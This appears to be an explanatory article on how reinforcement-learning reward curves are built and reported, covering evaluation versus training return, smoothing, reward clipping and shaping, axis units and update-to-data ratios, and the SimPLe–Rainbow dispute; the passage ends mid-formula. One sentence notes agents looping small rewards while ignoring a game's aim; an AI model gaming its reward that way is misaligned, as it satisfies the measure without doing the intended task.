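# How reward curves are reported in reinforcement learning, and what they show about generalisation

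## How a reward curve is made

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a set of mathematics questions. At each step it observes the environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, and it learns by changing this policy to increase its total reward.

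A reward curve plots the reward an agent earns against the amount of training it has had. Many papers call it a learning curve. Researchers use it as standard evidence that one method learns faster or better than another, and readers often take a rising curve as a sign that the agent has learned something general.

### From one episode to a curve

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) builds a reward curve from a very small task. An agent moves through a grid maze and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 on every other step. An episode is one attempt, from the starting state to the goal. The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode.

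With a plain sum, every completed episode in this maze would have a return of exactly 1, however long the agent wandered. So Patterson and colleagues discount later rewards, multiplying by a factor γ for each step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ

Here n is the number of steps in the episode. Only the last reward is not zero, which leaves G = γⁿ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99, an agent that reliably reaches the goal in 15 to 17 steps, close to the best possible, has a return of about 0.84 to 0.86. An agent that needs 200 steps gets about 0.13, and one that needs a few thousand gets practically nothing. (Atari scores and most other published returns are plain sums, with no discount.)

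The agent in this example learns with Expected Sarsa, an old and simple method that keeps a table of estimates, one for each move in each cell, and corrects the table after every step. Patterson and colleagues plot each episode's return at every step of that episode, so the curve for a single agent looks like a staircase. It starts just below 0.2 because the agent stumbled on the goal in under 200 steps. The next episode took so long that its return was almost zero, so the curve drops and stays flat for a long stretch. After that the returns climb, and by the end they stay near the best possible value.

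That is one run, a complete training of an agent from scratch. Another run of the same algorithm gives a different staircase, because many agents start from random initial settings and each agent's experience depends on chance in the environment and on the actions it happens to try. Researchers usually identify a run by its random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat and an agent to an individual animal. Testing one rat in a maze would not be enough to judge the subspecies. They trained 30 agents and found a wide gap between the best and the worst. They plotted the individual curves and drew a thick line through them for the mean of all 30, which is what a published reward curve usually shows.

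A larger agent's policy is a neural network with up to millions of adjustable weights. The agent alternates between collecting experience and updating the weights, and researchers pause training at intervals to measure its performance. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) uses a typical schedule for Atari games. Training consists of 200 iterations of one million frames (screen images) each, and after every iteration the researchers freeze the network and let it play for at least another 500,000 frames. The average return during this play is one point on the curve. The frozen network is a checkpoint, a copy of the agent at that point in training, and researchers often save checkpoints to disk. Each run takes 200 million frames of training plus at least 100 million of measurement, and the researchers do five runs with different seeds for each of 55 games.

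Each point is an average over several episodes because returns vary widely from one episode to the next, but even the averages are noisy. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learns Atari games from the screen image. The paper's reward curves are so noisy that learning hardly seems to make steady progress. The paper attributes this to small changes in the weights, which can greatly change which states of the game the agent visits and therefore its score. Some researchers smooth noisy curves to make them easier to read, but this hides part of the variation.

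The last step is to average across runs and draw a shaded band around the mean. The band shows either the spread between runs or the uncertainty about the mean, which are different quantities. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) reviews a selection of the field's key papers. The bands in those papers showed one standard deviation, half a standard deviation, the full range from lowest to highest run, or a 95% confidence interval. Several papers had no band or did not explain the one they used.

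The thick line is usually based on only a few runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that 3 to 10 runs per task is typical. Researchers do so few because each run takes a lot of computing time. By the paper's figures, five runs on each of 50-odd Atari games at the standard length take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

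### The main test beds

Most reward curves in research on game-playing agents come from the Arcade Learning Environment. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built it around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977 (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The reward at each step is typically the change in the game's score, and an episode lasts from the reset until the game is over. In their own tests of learning agents, the researchers reported only final performance, not curves. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes, tested them for 500 more with learning switched off, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

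Two training budgets have since become customary. The long one is 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at normal speed. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, attributed its popularity to researchers wanting to compare new agents with DQN's published results. The short budget comes from Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, who allowed their agent 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. The agent acts once every four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, which is one five-hundredth of the long budget. This test, called Atari 100k, is still used, for example in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), which reports results for five runs on each of 26 games.

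Simulated robot tasks usually run on MuJoCo, short for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact", a physics engine in which researchers make jointed figures walk, hop or reach. Returns on the early MuJoCo tasks are hard to compare with one another because each task has its own scale, as *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) points out. The DeepMind Control Suite, also built on MuJoCo, uses the same scale for all its benchmark tasks. In *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), Tassa, Doron and colleagues kept the reward between 0 and 1 per step and fixed the episode at 1,000 steps, so every curve has a vertical axis from 0 to 1,000. In their running task, the reward of a two-legged "cheetah" rises in proportion to its forward speed and stops rising at 10 metres per second. Training budgets are shorter than the long Atari budget. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) uses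 500,000 steps for agents that receive the robot's state as a list of numbers and a million for agents that see only camera images.

Procgen is a set of 16 arcade-style games with procedurally generated levels, so an agent can meet a new layout in every episode. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues train agents for 200 million steps by default in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They call this number arbitrary and say they took it from Atari practice.

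Language models trained with reinforcement learning also have reward curves. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers a prompt and a program checks the answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a work on training open language models. The checker replaces a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, lists typical checkers, including unit tests for code and exact matching of the final answer in mathematics. An episode is one answer to one prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the height of the curve is the share of answers that pass.

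### Putting different games on one scale

A curve for one task can show raw returns. Machado and colleagues value learning curves because they show how fast an agent learns, the highest level it reaches, how stable the result is, and whether further gains are likely, but they note that nobody can take in sixty curves at once. Raw Atari scores also cannot be averaged sensibly across games, because their scales differ too much. A professional games tester scored about 12 points in *Boxing* and nearly 70,000 in *Private Eye*.

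The usual remedy is the human-normalised score. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, Google DeepMind's announcement of DQN, gave it as a percentage; as a fraction it is

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The normalised score is 0 for random play and 1 for the reference human. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference values, which go back to the DQN research. For *Breakout* they are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human, so an agent that averages 16.1 points has a normalised score of (16.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 14.4 / 28.8 = 0.5.

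The range of normalised scores varies between games. In *Pong* the references are −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human, and the highest possible score is 21, so no agent can get above about 1.18. In *Boxing*, where the references are 0.1 and 12.1, a score of 100 normalises to more than 8. *Boxing* can therefore raise a plain average over games much more than *Pong* can. What counts as "human level" also depends on which human is tested. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played these games, and in *Asterix* that player averaged 620 points against 288 for random play. Their best learning agent averaged 987. Its normalised score would be 2.1 with their references, but 0.09 with the customary ones, which are 8,503 for a professional and 210 for random play. This comparison is rough because the two sets of references come from different experiments.

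### Two agents and three claims

In this invented example, two agents, A and B, learn the same task. Researchers evaluate each agent at the start and after every 100,000 environment steps, and average the reward over several runs. A higher average is better.

| Environment steps | 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of A | 0 | 40 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
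| Return of B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

A learns quickly and then levels off, while B starts slowly but keeps climbing. Which is better depends on the training budget. A leads by 55 to 30 at 200,000 steps, they tie at 300,000, and B leads by 90 to 60 at 500,000.

Even with the budget fixed at 500,000 steps, which agent is better depends on the statistic. B has the higher final return, but A has the higher average over the six measurements (45.8 against 45.0), which is a crude form of the area under the curve. B is the better choice for someone who only needs a good policy at the end of training, while A is a reasonable choice for someone whose agent has to perform well while it learns. Comparing the agents therefore requires choosing both a budget and a statistic, and reporting a single number involves both choices, whether or not the paper gives reasons for them.

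Researchers draw different kinds of conclusion from reward curves, sometimes in the same paper. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) present Wayfarer, an agent that discovers reusable skills while it plays. They report that it achieves the best results on ten especially hard Atari games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, that it learns substantially faster, and that its skills remain effective in parts of a game where it did not learn them. These claims concern the return reached, the data needed and generalisation, and each needs its own evidence.

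To say that one method reaches a higher return than another is to compare the heights of their curves at a particular point on the horizontal axis. In the table, B has the higher return at 400,000 and 500,000 steps, but not earlier.

To show that one method needs less data than another, researchers choose a target return and compare how far along the horizontal axis each curve reaches it. A reaches a return of 55 first, by 200,000 steps, while B takes somewhere between 200,000 and 300,000. But B reaches 80 at 400,000 steps, and A does not reach it in the period measured. Kaiser and colleagues used this kind of comparison to argue for their agent, SimPLe. On more than half of the games, Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN, needed at least twice as much experience to match SimPLe's score at 100,000 steps, and in *Freeway* it needed more than ten times as much. SimPLe's advantage shrank after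 others tuned Rainbow for small amounts of data. Kaiser and colleagues later reported that SimPLe scored higher than each of two retuned versions in 13 of the 26 games and lower in the other 13.

Showing that an agent can apply what it has learned to new situations requires returns from situations that were not part of its training. Comparing heights or distances on a single curve is not enough. Cobbe and colleagues therefore use two protocols for Procgen. To measure how much data a method needs, they train and test on the full range of levels the generator can produce. To measure generalisation, they train on a fixed set of 500 levels and test on the full range. The table for A and B has only one row per agent. If both agents were trained and tested on a single maze, B could have reached its 90 by memorising the way out.

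## Which reward is on the vertical axis

The returns of agents A and B are evaluation returns, measured in separate test episodes. Many published curves instead show the training return, which the agent earns while it is learning. An axis label such as "average reward" could refer to either, and the two can differ widely for the same agent at the same point in training.

### Training return and evaluation return

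A learning agent has to try actions that it does not rate highly, because it may be wrong about them. Under the common ε-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the one it currently rates highest. The training return includes any reward lost to these random actions. To measure the evaluation return, researchers freeze the policy and usually switch off exploration.

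Exploration can make training return much lower than evaluation return. Suppose an agent has learned to cross a narrow bridge in ten steps, and any random action makes it fall. With ε = 0.05, it takes all ten steps without a random action in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its training episodes. If crossing earns a reward of 1, its average training return is about 0.6, while its evaluation return with exploration off is 1. On Atari games, Machado and colleagues note that ε-greedy policies tend to score better than purely greedy ones, and that many published evaluations keep the random actions. So a reader who knows that a curve shows evaluation return still has to check whether exploration was off.

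An episode may also be defined differently in training and evaluation. DQN's training episodes ended whenever the agent lost a life, but its evaluation episodes ran until the game was over. In a game with five lives, an agent that scores 20 points per life would have a return of 20 per training episode and 100 per evaluation episode.

Machado and colleagues want researchers to judge agents by their training return. They see reinforcement learning as continual improvement, which a test at the end of training does not measure. An agent could explore and play badly throughout training, then switch to its best policy for the test. They propose reporting the average return of the last *k* training episodes at several points. In their own Atari results, they use the last 100 episodes before 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. This needs no extra play, and an agent whose performance has collapsed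 by one of these points gets a low score there. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also use training return, defining an agent's performance as the average return over all the episodes of a run.

Evaluation return has the advantage of measuring one policy at a time, whereas the last 100 training episodes may come from many successive versions of the policy, some better than the current one and some worse. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much this matters. They trained agents on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 runs per task, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a widely used learning algorithm. To get a close estimate of each policy's true return, they ran it from 500 fixed starting states. They then tried to find the best policy of each run in two ways that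 needed fewer episodes, using either the average of the last 50 training episodes or five separate evaluation episodes. The evaluation episodes led to the better policy in about two thirds of the comparisons, but required about 20% more interaction than training alone. The result covers only PPO, which uses its training episodes directly to update the policy. This may partly explain why those episodes are a poor guide to the policy's quality.

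The right choice depends on how the agent will be used. If a robot has to do useful work while it learns, the training return measures how well it does that work. If the developers will freeze the policy before using it, the evaluation return is a better guide to how it will perform.

Sometimes the training return comes only partly from the learned policy. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) train a neural network alongside a hand-written controller that already reaches the goal. At first the controller chooses most of the actions. The network gradually takes over, and acts entirely alone only after 2.7 million of the 3 million training steps. The first nine tenths of the curve therefore reflect the network and the controller together, and the early part can be high even though the network has hardly learned anything.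 Bolychev and colleagues mark the handover with a dashed line and give separate results for the last 300,000 steps. They also report that the share of episodes reaching the goal dipped slightly as the controller's help ended.

### What well-known papers plot

The table shows what Huang and colleagues found in twelve of the papers they reviewed, with each paper listed under the name of the method it introduced. Most of the methods are general learning algorithms, but random network distillation, Never Give Up and Go-Explore are exploration methods.

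| Method | Return plotted | Shaded band | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (2015) | not specified | missing or unexplained | contradictory entries |
| A3C (2016) | not specified | missing or unexplained | no entry |
| PPO (2017) | not specified | missing or unexplained | probable, but not mentioned |
| TD3 (2018) | evaluation | half a standard deviation | contradictory entries |
| SAC (2018) | evaluation | lowest to highest run | none |
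| Rainbow (2018) | evaluation | unclear | mentioned, no method given |
| IQN (2018) | training | missing or unexplained | none |
| Random network distillation (2019) | training | no entry | no entry |
| MBPO (2019) | evaluation | one standard deviation | none |
| Never Give Up (2020) | evaluation | missing or unexplained | none |
| Go-Explore (2021) | evaluation | 95% confidence interval | described precisely |
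| REDQ (2021) | evaluation | one standard deviation | none |

Of the twelve papers that Huang and colleagues reviewed, seven plot evaluation return, two plot training return, and the three oldest do not specify which they plot. The reviewers found that papers almost never give reasons for these choices. They picked the papers for their importance, so the proportions may not hold for the field as a whole. Their review is also unclear about smoothing, because it lists TRPO and TD3 among both the papers with raw curves and those with smoothed ones.

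The bands in the table are not comparable with one another. If the runs of an agent have a mean return of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, a band of one standard deviation reaches from 800 to 1,200, while TD3's convention gives 900 to 1,100 for the same runs. A band from the lowest to the highest run, as in the SAC paper, tends to widen as researchers add runs, whereas a confidence interval narrows. (Which of these a band ought to show depends on what the reader wants to know about the runs.)

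### Smoothing and thinning

Smoothing usually means taking a trailing moving average, which replaces each point with the average of that point and several earlier ones. This delays and flattens sudden changes. In this invented example, an agent's return stays at 100 for a long time and then collapses, permanently in one case and for two evaluations in the other.

| Evaluation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
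|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent collapse: return | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of the last five | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief collapse: return | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean of the last five | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 100 |

On the smoothed curve, the permanent collapse looks like a steady decline over five evaluations. If training stopped at evaluation 4, the curve would end at 60 even though the agent was earning nothing. In the second case, the smoothed curve never falls below 60, and it is still at its lowest at evaluation 7, long after the agent has recovered. Machado and colleagues found such a collapse in the game *Centipede*, where an agent with hand-designed image features reached a high score early and then lost most of it.

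Some smoothing is hard to avoid when each evaluation covers few episodes. *Agentick* (2026), a benchmark for decision-making agents, tracks the success rate of PPO agents with one-episode evaluations. A raw curve would jump between 0 and 1, so the plotted curves are trailing means over 31 evaluations. Even then, if the episodes are independent, the plotted value for an agent that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 0.09. The benchmark's final scores come from a separate test with 25 seeds.

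Several papers from 2026 are more explicit than the older ones in the table, though so few examples can't show how common this has become. *Agentick* states the length of its averaging window. So do Bolychev and colleagues, who in one comparison average returns over 40 episodes and the share of episodes that reach the goal over 75. Tanaka and Mahmood say that they group the points of their curves into bins, and explain how in an appendix. *Quantum Optical Reinforcement Learning via Spectrum-Resolved Hong-Ou-Mandel Interference* (2026) plots the raw return of its main agent with the smoothed curve, so readers can see what the smoothing removed.

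Other papers still leave out important details. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) smooths evaluation returns with "a small moving window" but does not give the window's size when defining its metrics. The smoothing affects the reported numbers as well as the plotted curve, because the paper uses the smoothed returns to calculate how many steps an agent needs to reach a target. If the window is trailing, widening it will usually make a steadily improving agent appear to reach the target later.

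Researchers can also leave measurements out of a curve. In *Three Steps at a Time*, Korniak, Dybek and colleagues (2026) evaluate their goal-reaching agents 65 times during training but plot only 10 of these points "for readability". They disclose this, along with the number of seeds and the type of confidence interval. At their default length of 60 million steps, the evaluations are a little under a million steps apart. Ten evenly spaced points would be almost 7 million steps apart, so an agent could fail for 5 million steps and recover without the plot showing it. Readers would need the other 55 points to judge stability.

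### When two curves can share an axis

Comparing the heights of two reward curves makes sense only if both use the same reward function, even when both show unsmoothed evaluation return. The size of an improvement can also depend on the measure within a single set of runs. Korniak and colleagues changed an existing method so that it considers several actions at once. They report that, on the same tasks, this raised the time agents spent at the goal by 111% on average, and the share of successful episodes by 93%.

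Reward clipping often causes confusion about Atari results. The DQN researchers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1 during learning. This makes it easier to use the same settings for every game, but it can reverse the ranking of two agents. In a game with small targets worth 10 points and large ones worth 200, an agent that hits 20 small targets scores 200, and one that hits five large targets scores 1,000. After clipping, their returns are 20 and 5. A curve of clipped returns shows how well an agent does by the reward it learns from, which can differ from how well it plays as measured by the game score.

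Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can raise its game score by collecting small rewards in an endless loop while ignoring what a human player would consider the aim.

Designers often shape the reward by adding smaller rewards or penalties that guide the agent towards the goal, so the return combines several things. In one of the tasks of Bolychev and colleagues, a robot has to collect a moving treasure and then drive to a target. It receives 50 points for the treasure and loses points at every step in proportion to its distance from the target. Late in training, agents trained with the standard algorithm SAC collected the treasure in 99.8% of episodes but reached the target in only 11%. The hand-written controller always reached the target but collected the treasure in only 17% of episodes. A return curve does not distinguish between these two failures, so Bolychev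 and colleagues also report both success rates.

Changing the shaping changes the scale of the curve, as an experiment with a language model shows clearly. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They kept everything the same except the reward, for which they tried three designs:

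- Exact match pays 1 if the answer has the same words as a reference answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Word overlap pays partial credit, using the F1 score. This is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer.
- Word overlap with a floor is the same, except that an answer with no overlap still earns 0.1 if it is in the required format.

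If the reference answer is "New York City", the three designs pay as follows:

| Model's answer | Exact match | Word overlap | Overlap with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New York | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Boston, in the required format | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No usable answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curves start at different heights for this reason alone. Over the first ten training steps of the runs with one seed, about 4.5 to 4.8% of the model's answers matched exactly under all three reward designs. The average reward was 0.045 with exact match, 0.072 with word overlap and 0.113 with the floor. The gap of 0.041 between the last two would be consistent with the model giving a well-formed but completely wrong answer about four times in ten.

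The highest values that the same three runs reached during training were these:

| Reward design | Highest reward | Highest exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.216 | 21.6% |
| Word overlap | 0.314 | 21.9% |
| Overlap with floor | 0.358 | 20.5% |

The design with the floor had the highest reward and the lowest rate of exact answers, though the exact-match rates are too close, and come from too few runs, to show that the floor does harm. On a shared axis, its reward of 0.358 would appear far ahead of the 0.216 from a run that got slightly more answers exactly right. Jayadas and colleagues therefore rank the designs by exact match on held-out questions. By that measure, the exact-match reward came last for all three seeds when they compared the best results from the first 180 training steps.

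## What counts as a step on the horizontal axis

The horizontal axis shows the amount of training, which researchers measure in several units. Whichever unit they use, comparing methods at the same point on the axis holds one resource equal and lets others vary.

| Unit | What it holds equal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | attempts at the task | how much experience each attempt contains |
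| Frames | playing time in the game | how many decisions the agent makes |
| Environment steps | decisions | playing time per decision, and the amount of learning between steps |
| Gradient updates | corrections to the network | how much experience the agent collects, and the size of each correction |
| Wall-clock time | hours of waiting | differences in hardware and programming |
| Computation | arithmetic operations | how much experience the agent collects, and how fast the hardware works |

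### Episodes

Bellemare and colleagues trained each of their Atari agents for 5,000 episodes. Machado and colleagues object that this can mislead, because in many games a better agent survives longer and so gets more data. If one agent averages 500 steps per episode and another averages 2,000, then 5,000 episodes give the first 2.5 million steps of experience and the second 10 million. An agent that learns a good policy early therefore gets extra training, which can widen its lead. Episode lengths also differ between games, so the same number of episodes provides much more experience in some games than in others.

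In a maze, the bias is reversed. A good agent reaches the goal in about 16 steps and a poor one may need 200, so after 100 episodes the poor agent has had more than ten times as much experience. This bias disappears when every episode has the same length, as in the DeepMind Control Suite, where 100 episodes are always 100,000 steps.

### Frames and environment steps

Atari researchers now usually count frames. Most Atari agents don't choose an action for every frame, however. With a frame skip of 4, the agent chooses an action and the emulator repeats it for four frames before the agent chooses again. This speeds up training and makes the learning problem simpler. The console shows 60 frames per second, so the conversions are:

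environment steps = frames / 4

playing time in seconds = frames / 60

At four frames per step, the long Atari budget of 200 million frames (38 days of play) is 50 million steps, and the short budget of 100,000 steps (about two hours) is 400,000 frames. SimPLe, the agent of Kaiser and colleagues, took slightly more than the short budget: 102,400 steps in 16 batches of 6,400, which is 409,600 frames or 114 minutes.

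Confusing frames with steps introduces a fourfold error, which can greatly change the score a reader expects. *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency* (Kielak, 2020) reports that Rainbow, with its standard settings, had a median human-normalised score across 26 games of 3.6% after 500,000 steps and 74.8% after 2 million. Since 2 million frames is only 500,000 steps, someone who read "2 million frames" as "2 million steps" would expect the higher score when the agent had reached only the lower one.

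The choice of unit also affects comparisons between agents with different frame skips. In 200 million frames, an agent with a skip of 4 makes 50 million decisions and one with a skip of 5 makes 40 million. Machado and colleagues prefer to count all frames, including skipped ones, because researchers choose the frame skip as part of the method. They also note that papers don't report frame skipping consistently.

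The same ambiguity arises with robot simulators. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) train camera-based agents for a million environment steps with an action repeat of 2. The agents make half a million decisions if the repeats count as steps, and a million if they don't.

Step counts normally leave out evaluation. *Acme* (Hoffman, Shahriari and colleagues, 2020), which describes a software library for reinforcement learning, uses the term "actor steps" to make clear that the count includes only the interaction that produces training data. Leaving out evaluation is reasonable when comparing learning methods, but evaluation episodes also take up time when training a physical robot.

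### Gradient updates and the update-to-data ratio

Two agents can take the same number of steps in the environment but make very different numbers of gradient updates. DQN and many later agents store each step in a replay buffer as a transition, a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed. For each gradient update, the agent draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer and adjusts its network's weights to fit them better. It can make as many updates as the researchers choose without taking another step.

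The update-to-data ratio, often written σ, is the number of gradient updates per environment step. The original DQN and Rainbow make one update every four steps, so σ = 0.25. Raising σ lets an agent learn more from the same experience but requires more computation. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, demonstrated this in a small grid maze by varying the number of updates per step and counting the steps an agent needed to complete 25 episodes. An agent that replayed stored transitions and one that learned a model of the maze benefited similarly from more updates.

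Batch size matters too, so Hoffman and colleagues count how many transitions the agent replays for each new one it collects, which is σ multiplied by the batch size. Their default for D4PG, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots, is one update every eight steps with a batch of 256, or 32 replayed transitions per step.

Changing the unit can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose agent A from the first section makes eight updates per step and agent B makes one. After 500,000 updates, B has taken 500,000 steps and A only 62,500. A's return was 0 at the start and 40 at 100,000 steps, so linear interpolation gives A a return of 25 at 62,500 steps.

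| Gradient updates | 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of A (8 updates per step) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Return of B (1 update per step) | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

When the horizontal axis counts environment steps, A is ahead until 300,000 steps. When it counts updates, B is ahead from the first measurement after the start. A learns more per environment step, but B learns more per update.

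A higher ratio doesn't always help. Hoffman and colleagues trained D4PG with different numbers of replayed transitions per step, using ten seeds for each setting. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, more replay sped up learning across the whole range tested. On tasks with a simulated humanoid, the default of 32 worked best in the long run. Agents with 128 learned fastest at first but seemed to settle on a worse policy, and agents with 512 were unstable.

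They tentatively suggest that some tasks are easier to learn from old experience. In the pendulum task, an agent can judge how good an action is without knowing much about what it will do next. For a running humanoid, letting the body fall forward is good only if the other leg then comes forward to catch it, so the action's value depends closely on the current policy.

### The dispute over SimPLe

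SimPLe, which led Rainbow at 100,000 steps when Kaiser and colleagues released their first results in March 2019, is a model-based agent, meaning it learns to predict how its environment will behave. It plays the real game for 6,400 steps, trains a network to predict the next frame and the reward, then uses PPO to improve its policy inside this predicted game. It repeats the cycle 15 times. By the end, it has taken 15.2 million steps in the predicted game, or nearly 150 for every real one, but the horizontal axis shows only the real steps.

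Rainbow is model-free, meaning it learns from real transitions without predicting frames. Kaiser and colleagues spent considerable time tuning it for performance at a million steps, but the main comparison used a tenth of that budget.

Three months later, van Hasselt and colleagues argued that SimPLe's advantage was surprising. If an agent used a perfect model only to predict what follows from situations it had met, the predictions would match the transitions in a replay buffer. An imperfect model used this way should therefore do no better than replay. A model might help in other ways, for instance by letting the agent look ahead from its current situation before it acts. SimPLe, however, used its model mainly to produce practice data by predicting short sequences, usually of 50 steps, from real situations.

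They tested the argument by retuning Rainbow for the short budget, with three changes:

- The agent made one update per step instead of one every four steps.
- It started learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000.
- It used the actual rewards of the next 20 steps, instead of 3, before relying on its own estimate of later rewards.

The first two changes raised the number of updates in 100,000 steps from 20,000 to about 98,000. The retuned agent replayed about 3.2 million transitions in total, fewer than the 15.2 million that SimPLe drew from its model.

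The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median human-normalised score after 70,000 steps, and its median was roughly 25% higher at 100,000. It scored higher in 17 of the 26 games. These comparisons used the first version of SimPLe, which Kaiser and colleagues later improved enough to tie with the retuned Rainbow.

Kielak reached a similar result independently, in a paper submitted to a conference in September 2019. He calculated that SimPLe's training in the predicted game would amount to 31.5 updates per real step if its learning component were DQN. He then gave Rainbow eight updates per step, 32 times its usual number, and changed its exploration schedule and some other settings to suit the short budget. His agent and SimPLe each scored higher in 13 games. In *Freeway*, where SimPLe had shown its largest advantage over the original baseline, his agent scored 25 points and SimPLe scored 16.7.

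Which agent scores higher overall depends on whether one takes the median or the mean across the 26 games. Kielak reports median human-normalised scores of 20.4% for his agent and 10.2% for SimPLe, but the means of the same scores are about 29% and 37%. His agent finished training within 24 hours on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

Kielak also examined Episodic Backward Update, a variant of DQN that replays whole episodes from end to start. With training limited to 2.5 million steps, it had beaten standard DQN in 20 of the 25 games he selected. When he let DQN make one update per step instead of one every four, the variant beat it in only 14.

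He concludes that the recent gains in data efficiency came from more updates per step and not from the new methods. His results support the narrower claim that SimPLe's lead over its original baseline was not evidence that learning a model saves data, because a model-free agent could do about as well with more updates. They don't show that the model contributed nothing. Each agent won some games by a wide margin, which suggests different strengths, and neither he nor van Hasselt and colleagues changed only the number of updates in their main comparison. The calculation of 31.5 updates per step is also hypothetical, since SimPLe uses PPO.

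Kielak's figures also include a real example like agents A and B. After 500,000 steps, his frequently updated Rainbow had a median score of 32.9%, compared with 3.6% for the standard version. But the standard version scored much higher with fewer updates. It reached 74.8% after at most 500,000 updates, spread over 2 million steps, whereas the frequently updated version scored 20.4% after about 640,000 updates.

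### A formula for trading data against computation

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, measured how much data additional updates save. They studied three algorithms that learn from replay, on 12 simulated robot tasks. For each task they set a target return and recorded how many environment steps the agent needed to reach it at different update-to-data ratios. The results fit this formula:

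D(σ) = D_min + (β / σ)^α

D is the number of steps needed, and β and α are constants fitted to the data. As σ rises, the second term shrinks towards zero and D approaches D_min, so according to the formula the agent needs at least D_min steps however much it computes.

The computation needed to reach the same target is

C(σ) = 10 · N · B(σ) · σ · D(σ)

N is the number of weights in the network, B is the batch size, and σ · D is the total number of updates. The factor of 10 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each transition in a batch. A forward pass through the network takes about two operations per weight, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about four. Each update needs three forward passes and one backward pass, which gives 3 × 2 + 4 = 10. The count covers only the network that estimates the value of actions, not the one that chooses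 them.

The best batch size, B, falls as the ratio σ rises. Rybkin and colleagues explain that an agent with many updates per step sees the same transitions repeatedly and can overfit to them, and that smaller batches reduce this repetition. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, also falls. Researchers who raise σ without adjusting these settings may therefore underestimate how much the extra updates can help.

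For the running "cheetah" of the DeepMind Control Suite, the fitted constants give

D(σ) = 350,000 × (1 + (σ / 0.45)^−0.74)

B(σ) = 565 × σ^−0.47

The table works out both formulas for four ratios.

| Updates per step | Steps needed | Total updates | Batch size | Computation (σ = 1 is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 544,000 | 0.54 million | 565 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 466,000 | 0.93 million | 408 | 1.24 |
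| 4 | 419,000 | 1.68 million | 294 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 392,000 | 3.13 million | 213 | 2.17 |

Going from one update per step to eight saves 28% of the steps but slightly more than doubles the computation. Each doubling of the updates per step saves fewer steps than the one before, from 78,000 for the first doubling to 27,000 for the third.

Whether the saving is worth it depends on the cost of a step. Rybkin and colleagues define a total budget

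F = C + δ · D

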